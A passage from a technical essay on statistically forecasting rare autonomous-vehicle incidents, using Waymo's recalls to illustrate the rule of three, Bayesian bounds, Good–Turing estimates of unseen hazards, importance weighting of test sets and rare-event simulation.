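This is arguably a new defect in the fleet's operation but an old kind of hazard. Waymo might reduce such errors by requiring a second agent to confirm the answer or by having the car stay stopped whenever it sees a stop arm. Neither change would necessarily help with school-bus violations with other causes. Waymo's gate collisions also continued after an update, probably for more than one reason.

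So far, the record supports only part of the argument for learning across a fleet. Waymo has repeatedly installed new software in thousands of cars within weeks, which no authority could do with human drivers. Its fixes may have prevented many incidents that nobody will ever count. But the later school-bus and closed-lane events show that a fix can reach every car without ending the hazard. If a fix prevents only some incidents, the expected number of repeats is

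(old rate × miles before the fix) + (remaining rate × miles after it)

The second term keeps growing as long as the fleet drives. If a fix prevented 90% of horse collisions, a fleet driving 208 million miles a year would still have one every two years, and a fleet five times as large would have one every five months.

### When an update causes the failure

The school-bus failure began with a release dated August 20, 2025, in which Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had features that keep cars from blocking buses, and they had apparently not caused this problem before. With the new predictions, they sometimes made a car drive past a bus it should have waited for. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses.

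Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles before that release, but those miles provided no evidence about a failure that did not exist yet. Over all of the roughly 155 million miles driven through mid-November, the 12 citations amount to one per 13 million miles. Over the 18 million miles when the faulty software was in wide use, they amount to one per 1.5 million, a rate more than eight times as high.

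Analysts can allow for software changes by counting each mile driven on old software as a fraction of a mile, with a smaller fraction when more has changed. At a quarter, 100 million old miles count as 25 million. This method is reasonable for a small change, such as a new map, but the right fraction is hard to judge when a change in one part of the software can cause a failure in another.

Another way is to estimate the chance that an update introduces a fault. Suppose a failure normally happens once in 100 million miles, but each monthly update has a 1% chance of raising the rate to one in 1.5 million until the next update. For a fleet that drives 17 million miles a month,

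expected count per month = (99% × 0.17) + (1% × 11.3) ≈ 0.28

The small chance of a bad update raises the expected number of incidents by about two-thirds. It also clusters incidents in a new way, because nearly all months have zero or one, while a bad month has about 11. Over five years of monthly updates, the chance of at least one bad month is about 45%. An operator that looked only at its past miles might not see this risk until a bad update occurred.

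Companies can limit the damage by giving a new release to a few cars first, but those cars may not drive far enough to reveal a rare fault. If 5% of Waymo's fleet had driven the August release for four weeks, those cars would have covered about 400,000 miles and had only a 23% chance of a school-bus citation. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation came about a week later.

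Fixes carry this risk too. The cars that entered construction zones in May sometimes did so to avoid other freeway hazards, much as the cars that passed school buses did so to avoid blocking them. Waymo's summer fix gave construction zones more priority. That should keep more cars out of closed lanes, but it could also make a car slower to leave its lane when there is debris ahead. The miles Waymo drove before the change cannot rule this out.

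## What miles without a failure can show about a rare hazard

Suppose that a fleet has driven 20 million miles without hitting a utility pole, and that neither its software nor its driving conditions will change. A fleet that hits a pole every 100 million miles on average would have an 82% chance of driving that far without hitting one, so the clean record doesn't show that the cars never hit poles. To find out how high the rate could be, the operator can work out which rates would have made a clean record unlikely.

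If incidents are independent and happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−r × n). Setting that chance to 5% gives

exp(−r × n) = 0.05, so r × n ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in n miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ n per mile, so the expected count over the next M miles is at most about 3 × M ÷ n. For 20 million test miles and 200 million miles of service,

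upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ 20 million ≈ 1 per 6.7 million miles

upper bound on the expected count = 3 × 200 million ÷ 20 million = 30

The true expected count could be anywhere from zero to 30, and the test gives no reason to prefer 30. If it were 30, the actual count would usually be between 20 and 41. The 95% confidence level means that a fleet with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

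A fleet can drive millions of miles without a type of collision that would still happen many times a year in a larger fleet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reported no road departures, rollovers or collisions with fixed objects in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Test drivers were in the cars for nearly all of those miles, so Waymo simulated what would have happened if they had not taken over. The simulations added 29 contacts, none with a fixed object. By the rule of three, the rate of collisions with fixed objects could still have been as high as 0.49 per million miles, or about 100 a year at the fleet's current mileage. In 2023 and 2024, Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 0.32 times per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 14% chance of driving 6.1 million miles without such a collision.

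A record can also look clean because the log omits something. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can override a car's driving software. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to know whether it was necessary. In the paper's example, 50,000 decisions include two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. If the log records the four failures but not their types, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic estimate.

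### From a clean test to a probability

An operator may want to know the chance that the next 200 million miles will also be clean. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it requires a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test. A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After n clean miles, each rate gets a weight proportional to exp(−r × n), the chance that it would have produced the clean record. Averaging the chance of M more clean miles over those weights gives

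chance of no incident in the next M miles = n ÷ (n + M) = 20 ÷ 220 ≈ 9%

The same calculation gives an average of 10 incidents in those miles and a 6% chance of 30 or more. The chance of no incidents in another 20 million miles would be 50%.

The main objection is that the answer depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior treats a rate between one and two incidents per thousand miles as just as plausible as a rate below one per thousand, although no company would put a car with the higher rate on the road. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates. Using it raises the estimated chance of 200 million miles without an incident from 9% to 30% for the same test result. More incident-free miles would rule out more of the high rates, but they could not show which of the remaining low rates is correct.

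An assessor cannot simply trust the developer's estimate. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The average failure probability is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the 10% doubt. Testing is good at removing this kind of doubt. A system that fails once in 100 missions would almost certainly fail during 1,000 of them, so 1,000 missions without a failure would lower the average to about one in 7 million.

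Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher in London, and his colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) so that an assessor need not choose a complete prior. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the software has no fault of this kind. CBI then finds the least favorable prior consistent with this belief and uses it to calculate the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use CBI to calculate upper bounds on the failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use it to calculate the chance of future operation without a failure.

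The next table uses both versions for the fleet with 20 million clean miles.

| Starting belief | 95% upper bound on expected incidents in 200 million miles | Chance of no incident in 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None (rule of three) | 30 | No answer |
| Flat prior | 30 | 9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 19 | 30% |
| CBI, 90% sure that there is no fault | 7 | At least 93% |
| CBI, 10% sure that there is no fault | 51 | At least 16% |

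For the 93%, the worst case is a fault that causes an incident about once every 80 million miles. It would have a 78% chance of going unnoticed in the test and a 92% chance of causing an incident in the next 200 million miles. A much more frequent fault would probably have appeared in the test, and a much rarer one would be less likely to cause an incident later.

The last row has a higher upper bound than the flat prior but also a better chance of a clean record. Both are possible because the flat prior assigns zero probability to the software being free of the fault. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the most cautious for every question, so reusing the worst-case prior from one question in another can give too optimistic an answer.

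CBI still needs a starting belief, and most of the final confidence may come from it. In Bishop and colleagues' table, reaching 90% confidence in the next 200 million miles after 20 million miles without a failure requires 86% confidence before the test that there was no fault, so the test adds only four percentage points. An assessor could base the 86% on code checks, simulation or the record of similar systems, but some carefully developed systems have failed badly. Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

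The clean test contributes more to short forecasts. To be 90% sure of a clean week of 4 million miles, the assessor needs only 26% confidence beforehand. A company could therefore expand in stages, using each clean period to justify the next stage. But a growing fleet covers its forecast distance quickly. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, a fleet that has been driving for one year will drive ten times its past mileage in the next 2.3 years.

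Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone will be very confident that a car sold to the public for use on all roads has no dangerous faults. It is easier to believe that the software has no fault involving poles, especially if engineers have tested it on thousands of them.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a policy research organization. In 2016, they asked how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

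miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles (Strigini, 2021). Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

CBI can give a figure lower or higher than 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while an assessor with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

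Waymo probably passed Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, counting only rider-only miles, in early July 2026 and reached 350 million by early December. Their figure assumes that nobody died in a crash involving the cars. Waymo's published rates group deaths with serious injuries, and they imply about three crashes with either outcome through June. If one of them was fatal, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

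Showing a lower crash rate takes much less driving when the crashes are more common. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles in the places where Waymo operates, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Showing a modest improvement in a very low rate takes much longer. According to Zhao and colleagues, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show that automated vehicles have a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. Waymo's current fleet would take 24 years to drive that far.

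These figures are for deaths from all causes. A regulator would need 27.5 billion miles without a death from one kind of hazard to show that the hazard causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers cause in total. Waymo's current fleet would take more than 130 years to drive that far.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock assumed the system and the way people used it would stay the same. Software updates and moves to new cities break this assumption. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to make the same safety claim in another. If an assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs to drive another 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the company needs to drive about 170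 million.

The second figure is higher than the 69 million miles the company needed in the first city because the assessor starts from a different belief. In the first city, the assessor began with 90% confidence that the cars were extremely safe. In the second, the assessor begins only with a belief about how the two cities compare, and a 20% chance that the new city is more dangerous leaves a lot of doubt.

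Tests can also be correlated, for example when cars drive the same streets every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends CBI to an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. In one of its examples, additional clean tests eventually reduce confidence in the software, because a very long clean run can make it more likely that the tests were repeating the same conditions and so provide less evidence about new ones. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults.

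### Failure rates too low to test

The problem is older than automated cars. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some systems need failure rates so low that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate them. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument about life-critical software. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand airplanes flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours.

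As Bishop and colleagues summarize it, Littlewood and Strigini's argument is that nobody could convincingly show that complex software had no faults, and that showing the remaining faults were harmless enough would take too much testing. The argument also applies to forecasts, because an operator who wants assurance about far more driving than it has observed must rely mainly on what it believed beforehand.

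Adding a second safety system does not remove the need for extensive testing. Suppose the driving software misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000, and a separate emergency braking system also misses one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same vehicle once in 100 million encounters. But fog could blind both systems at once, and separate tests would not show how often that happens. Testing the two together to support the one-in-100-million rate would take about 300 million encounters without a miss.

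According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept development assurance instead of statistical proof that software meets the limit. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good engineering, plus independent checks that include statistical testing, and the systems involved are usually only one of several layers of protection. Neither approach is easy to apply to cars, because established ways of checking ordinary software do not work well for machine learning.

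### Many negligible hazards

A fleet can have frequent incidents even if each kind of hazard is negligible. In the earlier example, 100 kinds of failure each occurred once in 200 million miles, and together they caused a crash every 2 million miles.

The next table keeps that total rate but divides it equally among different numbers of hazard kinds. At that rate, a 20-million-mile test would have about 10 incidents. We assume that engineers then permanently fix every kind that appeared in the test, but make no further fixes.

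| Number of kinds | Average miles between incidents of one kind | Kinds seen in the test | Incidents in the next 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 million | 6 | 37 |
| 100 | 200 million | 10 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 20 billion | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, each kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in the test. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would meet any particular kind about once a century, but it would have about 100 incidents a year across all kinds. Fixing the 10 kinds that appeared in the test would prevent only one incident in 1,000.

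Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, calls this the heavy-tail problem. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds of events together make up a large share of the total. Koopman argues that if surprises on the road have a heavy tail, a company can keep fixing every surprise it meets and still meet new ones almost as often. Road testing would then stop improving safety long before the cars were safe enough.

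If a test had no failures of any kind, the rule of three would apply to all hazards combined. The expected total over the next 200 million miles would then be at most 30 failures, whether they came from ten kinds of hazard or 10,000. If the test had 10 failures and engineers fixed them, the company would still need another 20 million miles without a failure on the new software to make the same claim.

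### The curse of rarity

Engineers can find it hard to learn about a rare hazard even when they know it exists. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that nearly all driving data contain little information about safety-critical events, so the data needed grow sharply as those events become rarer.

Liu and Feng mainly argue that the rarity of critical moments can hinder training. A neural network learns by repeatedly using a sample of data to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to this estimate on average but still adds random noise. If one moment in a million is critical, the estimate's variance can be a million times higher than it would be without the noise from ordinary moments. The network may then adjust its parameters in the wrong direction.

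The factor of a million holds only if ordinary moments are as noisy as critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible early in training. Later, a network that already handles ordinary driving well may produce much less noise in ordinary moments, so the problem could be smaller.

One remedy is to train only on critical events. These should include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also needs examples of drivers avoiding a collision. But someone has to decide which moments are critical, and a drive that ends in a crash may have been ordinary until its last few seconds.

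Liu and Feng describe rarity as the root cause of the "long-tail challenge", but their argument differs from Koopman's. The curse of rarity can affect a single known hazard, such as a pickup towed backwards, and engineers can reduce the curse by staging the scene on a test track or simulating it thousands of times. Koopman's argument is about the number of different hazards, including those that engineers cannot stage because nobody has thought of them.

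Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, make dangerous events more frequent in simulation. If other cars cut in 1,000 times as often as they do in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This can give an unbiased crash rate from far fewer simulated miles. For Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, they estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times the human crash rate they used for comparison. In the tests, the software also sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts. The method can find failures that engineers did not expect, but only in situations that the simulated traffic can produce.

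Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. That finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it does not rule out a heavy tail. Waymo's collision with the utility pole required a rare combination of circumstances, yet someone classifying it by weather and traffic might have called the conditions normal.

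### Estimating the rate of new kinds

A company cannot list the hazards it has not met, but it can estimate how often it will meet them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). For driving, the Good–Turing estimate is

rate of incidents from unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ miles driven

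Kinds of hazard seen once help estimate the total rate of unseen kinds because they tend to be about as rare as those the fleet narrowly missed seeing. Suppose that one kind occurs at a rate of r per mile. The chance that it appears exactly once in n miles is r × n × exp(−r × n). The chance that it does not appear is exp(−r × n), and in that case it adds r to the rate of unseen kinds. On average, it therefore adds r × exp(−r × n), which is the chance of seeing it once divided by n. Adding up all the kinds, however many there are, shows that the expected rate of unseen kinds equals the expected number of kinds seen once divided by n.

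Suppose that a 20-million-mile test has 30 incidents of 14 kinds.

| Times the kind appeared | Number of kinds | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 |

Incidents of kinds not seen in the test occur at a rate of about 9 ÷ 20 million, or 0.45 per million miles. The overall rate in the test was 1.5 per million, so permanently fixing all 14 kinds that were seen would remove about 70% of incidents. If all 30 incidents had been of different kinds, fixing those kinds would remove almost no future incidents, which is the most extreme case of Koopman's heavy tail.

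Chance alone gives the 0.45 estimate a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) cites proofs that the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide incidents into kinds. Suppose the kind that appeared 11 times was collisions with gates. If an engineer counted each gate design as a separate kind, there could be 20 kinds seen once instead of nine, and the estimated rate would rise from 0.45 to 1 per million miles even though the cars had not changed. A useful definition would group incidents that the same fix would prevent.

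Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) encounter this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass* when they apply the idea to wearable motion sensors and hospital records. In both cases, they estimate that about 95% of a system's use falls into situations with fewer than five examples in the data. But the hospital data had only 275 admissions divided among detailed diagnosis codes, so most codes were bound to have few examples. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. Their 95% is therefore weak evidence about how well Good–Turing works in practice.

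### Forecasts beyond the test mileage

In the example, the expected number of incidents from unseen kinds over the next 200 million miles is 0.45 × 200 = 90 if engineers fix none of them. If engineers fix each kind after its first appearance, the number of incidents will equal the number of new kinds, which is much harder to forecast.

The next table shows two possibilities that would both give a rate of 0.45 per million miles for unseen kinds.

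| What the test missed | New kinds in the next 20 million miles | New kinds in the next 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 kinds, each once in 20 million miles | 6 | 9 |
| 4,500 kinds, each once in 10 billion miles | 9 | 89 |

The forecasts are similar for another 20 million miles but differ by a factor of ten for 200 million. A test with only 30 incidents can hardly distinguish between the two possibilities.

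Good and another statistician, George Toulmin, found a formula that uses all the counts in the test. If t is the ratio of future miles to test miles,

new kinds ≈ (kinds seen once × t) − (kinds seen twice × t²) + (kinds seen three times × t³) − …

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) illustrates the formula with butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. For another two years of trapping, t is 1, and the formula predicts 75 new species.

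In the driving example, the formula predicts 9 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 6 new kinds over another 20 million miles. For another 40 million, it predicts 2,038, although the fleet should have only about 18 incidents from unseen kinds. For another 200 million, it predicts about 100 billion. The predictions grow this quickly because the formula uses powers of t. At 200 million miles, t is 10, so the single kind that appeared 11 times contributes 10¹¹ to the total.

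The formula works well for short forecasts. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that its worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible when the new sample is no larger than the old one. Orlitsky and colleagues extended the formula to longer forecasts by stopping the sum at a random point and averaging over many such points, which prevents the largest terms from dominating. They also proved that, with any method, the longest reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

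In forecasts of new kinds of hazard, the sample size is the number of incidents, not the number of miles. Ignoring a constant factor, Orlitsky and colleagues' best error guarantee suggests that a forecast for ten times the test mileage would need roughly 4,000 incidents to do better than always guessing half the maximum.

There seem to be no published Good–Turing estimates for driving failures, but Waymo's recalls allow a rough one. By the end of 2024, its cars had driven about 50 million miles and had been in three kinds of collision that led to recalls. Two of those kinds, the towed pickup and the utility pole, had occurred once each, counting both collisions with the pickup as one. The estimated rate of incidents of unseen kinds was therefore 2 per 50 million miles, which would give about 12 over the roughly 300 million miles that followed.

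Waymo has since filed recalls for at least four new kinds of failure, involving school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. Its filings and the reports about them list at least 37 incidents, three times the forecast. Chance could explain part of the difference, because the forecast relied on only two kinds of failure that had each been seen once, and many of the freeway incidents came in clusters. Recalls are also an incomplete record of failures. But the driving had also changed since 2024, because Waymo had added freeway trips and released the software that caused the school-bus failures.

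## Turning test-set results into expected incidents per mile

Before engineers release new software, they have test results for it but no miles on the road. Suppose the software mishandles 3 of the 10,000 clips in a held-out test set. That error rate alone doesn't give the number of collisions to expect in a year, which also depends on how often the fleet will meet such situations and how often a mistake will lead to a collision. A forecast has to multiply four factors:

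expected incidents = miles × encounters per mile × conditional failure probability × chance that a failure becomes an incident

The last factor accounts for failures that do not lead to incidents, which the earlier examples counted as incidents. For example, a car that fails to detect a chain may turn onto another road before reaching it. With driver assistance, the factor also includes the chance that the driver does not intervene.

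| Factor | Where to measure it | Does a test set supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | The operator's records or published totals | No |
| Encounters per mile | Recordings of ordinary driving that nobody has filtered | Only if the clips are a random sample of driving |
| Conditional failure probability | Test sets, simulation and closed tracks | Yes, for the hazards it contains |
| Chance that a failure becomes an incident | Simulation of what happens next, or road records that include harmless failures | Rarely |

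Mileage is the easiest factor to obtain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) interpolates between Waymo's published mileage totals to match the miles to the dates of the crash reports.

Encounter rates take more work to measure. Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, measured how often human drivers turn at intersections. They searched 34.5 million miles of recordings from volunteers' cars and found about 2.1 million turns, or one every 16 miles. They also used the recordings and ten years of national crash data to calculate how often such turns led to events of different severity. Dividing the turns per mile by each of these rates gives the last column of the table.

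| Event during a turn at an intersection | Events per million miles | Turns per event |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crash | 24.3 | 2,500 |
| Crash of any severity | 9.1 | 6,700 |
| Vehicle in a nonfatal crash in police data | 0.89 | 68,000 |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 0.0015 | 41 million |

The last column is approximate, partly because in some of the events only the other vehicle was turning. Even so, the expected count of near-crashes is about 16,000 times that of fatal crashes, so a forecast has to state which kind of incident it covers.

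### Working backward from an acceptable rate

Engineers can also use the chain in reverse to find an acceptable failure rate for the software. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise from a system's design limits rather than from broken parts, includes an example. Suppose a company will accept one injury per 100 million miles from a certain hazard, and one failure in 20 injures someone. It can then accept one failure per 5 million miles. By the rule of three, it needs 15 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the software meets this limit. A test that counted only injuries would need 300 million miles without an injury.

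Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found several problems with the standard's version. One is that it allows for only one route to each harm, although there may be many. In their example, sheets of ice sliding off a truck could hit an automated car because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. An engineer has to calculate the risk from each route and add the results.

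The standard's example also assumes field data have already supplied most of the factors. Putze and colleagues object that those factors depend on the system. A car that drives mostly on highways will follow more trucks than one that avoids highways, so an encounter rate from one company's fleet, or from human drivers, may be wrong for another company's fleet. The chance that a failure becomes an incident also depends on the system, since a car that drives slowly past parked vehicles has more time to recover from a mistake.

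### A share of clips, frames or miles

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset shows why the units matter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, for testing models that plan a path directly from camera images. Each segment shows a situation that, according to the paper, occurs less than 0.03% of the time.

Suppose this meant 0.03% of 20-second clips, or about one in 3,333, and that the cars averaged 15 mph. Each clip would cover a twelfth of a mile, so a car would meet such a situation about every 280 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet about 14,400 of them a week.

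The 0.03% is a share of miles. Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. An automated search kept 6,888, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of what the search found. That leaves about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Converting those miles to encounters requires assuming how long each encounter lasts.

| Assumed length of one encounter | Average miles between encounters | Encounters in 4 million miles |
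|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 117 | 34,000 |
| A twelfth of a mile (20 seconds at 15 mph) | 258 | 15,500 |
| 1 mile | 3,090 | 1,300 |

The middle row differs from the first estimate only by rounding, because a share of clips equals a share of miles when every clip covers the same distance. But a car might pass a fallen scooter in 200 feet and drive through a construction zone for a mile, so the same 0.03% could mean 34,000 encounters a week with fallen scooters or 1,300 with construction zones.

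The search could also have missed some situations because it relied partly on labels that software had added to the recordings. Human reviewers might never have seen an object that the software overlooked, so the true share could be higher than 0.03%.

None of these figures is an encounter rate for a single hazard, because the dataset covers many kinds of situation, including construction zones, flooded roads, cyclists losing control and animals on the road. If a car meets one of these situations every 258 miles but a loose horse every 10 million miles, about one long-tail encounter in 39,000 involves a horse. A random selection of 4,021 such encounters would have a 10% chance of including one, so even a test set made entirely of rare situations may not contain a particular rare hazard.

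WOD-E2E scores rate the quality of a model's plans, so they can't be read as failure probabilities either. People rated three paths for each situation from 0 to 10. A model gets the rating of a path that its plan closely matches, or a lower score if its plan strays, with a minimum of 4. The best model that Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99. An average of about 8 could mean that every plan scored 8, or that two-thirds scored 10 and one-third scored 4. The share of situations in which a model scored below 6 would be more useful for a forecast, because the paper treats 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Even so, a bad plan on a recording might not lead to a collision on the road, because a real car makes a new plan several times a second and could correct the bad one.

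### Errors in successive frames

Developers often evaluate object detectors by counting errors in individual video frames. The cameras in WOD-E2E record 10 frames a second, so a 20-second segment contains 200 frames of the same encounter. Suppose a detector misses a chain across a driveway in 1% of frames. The table shows two ways this could happen over 100 encounters, or 20,000 frames.

| Pattern of errors | Missed frames | Encounters in which the car never detects the chain |
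|---|---|---|
| Two scattered frames in every encounter | 200 | 0 |
| Every frame of one encounter | 200 | 1 |

If the misses are scattered, the car should have no trouble, because its tracking software can fill a gap of one or two frames once it has detected an object. Counting each missed frame as a failure would greatly exaggerate the danger, because each of the 100 encounters would then include at least one failure.

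If the misses cluster, treating frames as independent greatly understates the danger. The chance of missing the chain in ten successive frames would be calculated as 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion, but in this case the car misses it throughout one encounter in 100. Errors usually cluster because whatever made the chain hard to see in one frame, such as low sun or a dark background, is still there a tenth of a second later.

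Correlation also reduces the amount of evidence in a clean test. If m frames come from each encounter and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

equivalent number of independent frames = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If an encounter has 200 frames with a correlation of 0.5 between them, those frames are equivalent to only about two independent tests. A developer with 200 such encounters and no missed frames might claim 40,000 successful tests and an error rate below one in 13,000. It would be safer to count each encounter as one test. The resulting 200 tests support only a rate below one in 67.

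Whether missing a hazard for one second matters depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard. A car going 15 mph travels 22 feet in that time and may still be able to stop, while one going 65 mph travels 95 feet. A test meant to support a forecast should therefore give one result per encounter, such as whether the car detected the chain early enough to stop.

### Test sets with too many hard cases

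Developers often fill a test set with hard cases because a random sample of driving would contain very few. This is a good way to find mistakes, but the overall failure rate in such a test is usually much higher than on the road. Developers can also make a test set too easy by removing blurry recordings or scenes that people found hard to label.

When Liu and colleagues tested the Autoware.Universe driving software, they deliberately sampled high-risk cases more densely than others. The software hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed outside a crosswalk, but this doesn't mean that it would hit 79% of such pedestrians on a real street.

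To correct for this, an engineer can give each test case a weight:

weight = share of such cases on the road ÷ share of such cases in the test

failure probability on the road = sum of the weights of the failed cases ÷ number of cases tested

This is importance weighting. In the usual notation, p(x) is the probability of case x on the road, q(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 if the software fails and 0 if it does not. For N test cases,

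failure probability ≈ (1 ÷ N) × Σ f(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Liu and colleagues' tests of cars cutting in suggest realistic shares for each level of risk. They grouped cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in recorded cut-ins. High-risk cases required braking as hard as the hardest 1%, medium-risk cases covered the next 9%, low-risk cases the next 70%, and trivial cases the remaining 20%. The table treats these percentages as shares of cut-ins on the road, but its test results are invented.

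| Risk | Share on the road | Cases tested | Failures | Weight per case | Contribution to the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 20% | 0 | – | – | Assumed zero |
| Low | 70% | 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.35% |
| Medium | 9% | 300 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.18% |
| High | 1% | 500 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.10% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 57 | | 0.63% |

The software failed in 5.7% of the test cases, but its estimated failure rate on the road is 0.63%, about a ninth of that. The single low-risk failure contributes more than half of the estimate because low-risk cut-ins are so common. One failure in 200 low-risk cases is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.01% to 2.8%, so even if the other two rates were exact, the total could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.2%. The developer concentrated on hard cases, which gave a good measurement of the high-risk failure rate but left the overall rate uncertain.

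Weighting cannot correct for cases missing from the test set. If the software failed in one in 200 of the omitted trivial cut-ins, the true failure rate would be 0.1 percentage points higher, but the test results would not show it. Similarly, a test set without horses cannot show how often the software fails around them.

### Rare-event simulation

Importance weighting is also what lets Liu and colleagues make dangerous events more common in simulation without exaggerating the crash rate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, explain why ordinary simulation is so slow. To estimate a crash probability p with a typical relative error of ε,

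simulations needed ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

With ordinary sampling, it takes 100 million simulations to estimate the rate of a crash that happens once in a million encounters with an error of 10%. An adaptive method repeatedly adjusts the simulated traffic toward the most dangerous cases it has found. In a highway test, it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

The reduction in testing can be much larger for a narrow hazard. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) simulated cars changing lanes in front of a simple automated vehicle. It estimated from 7,840 simulations that one lane change in 1.35 million would cause a crash. Ordinary sampling would have needed 55 million simulations.

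The researchers had taken their lane changes from more than 2 million miles of real driving, so their result can go through the whole chain. Of the 403,581 lane changes they found, they based their model on the 173,692 in which the following car was closing in on the one ahead. That is about one every 12 miles, or 18 million in 208 million miles. One crash per 1.35 million would give

expected count = 18 million ÷ 1.35 million ≈ 13 crashes a year

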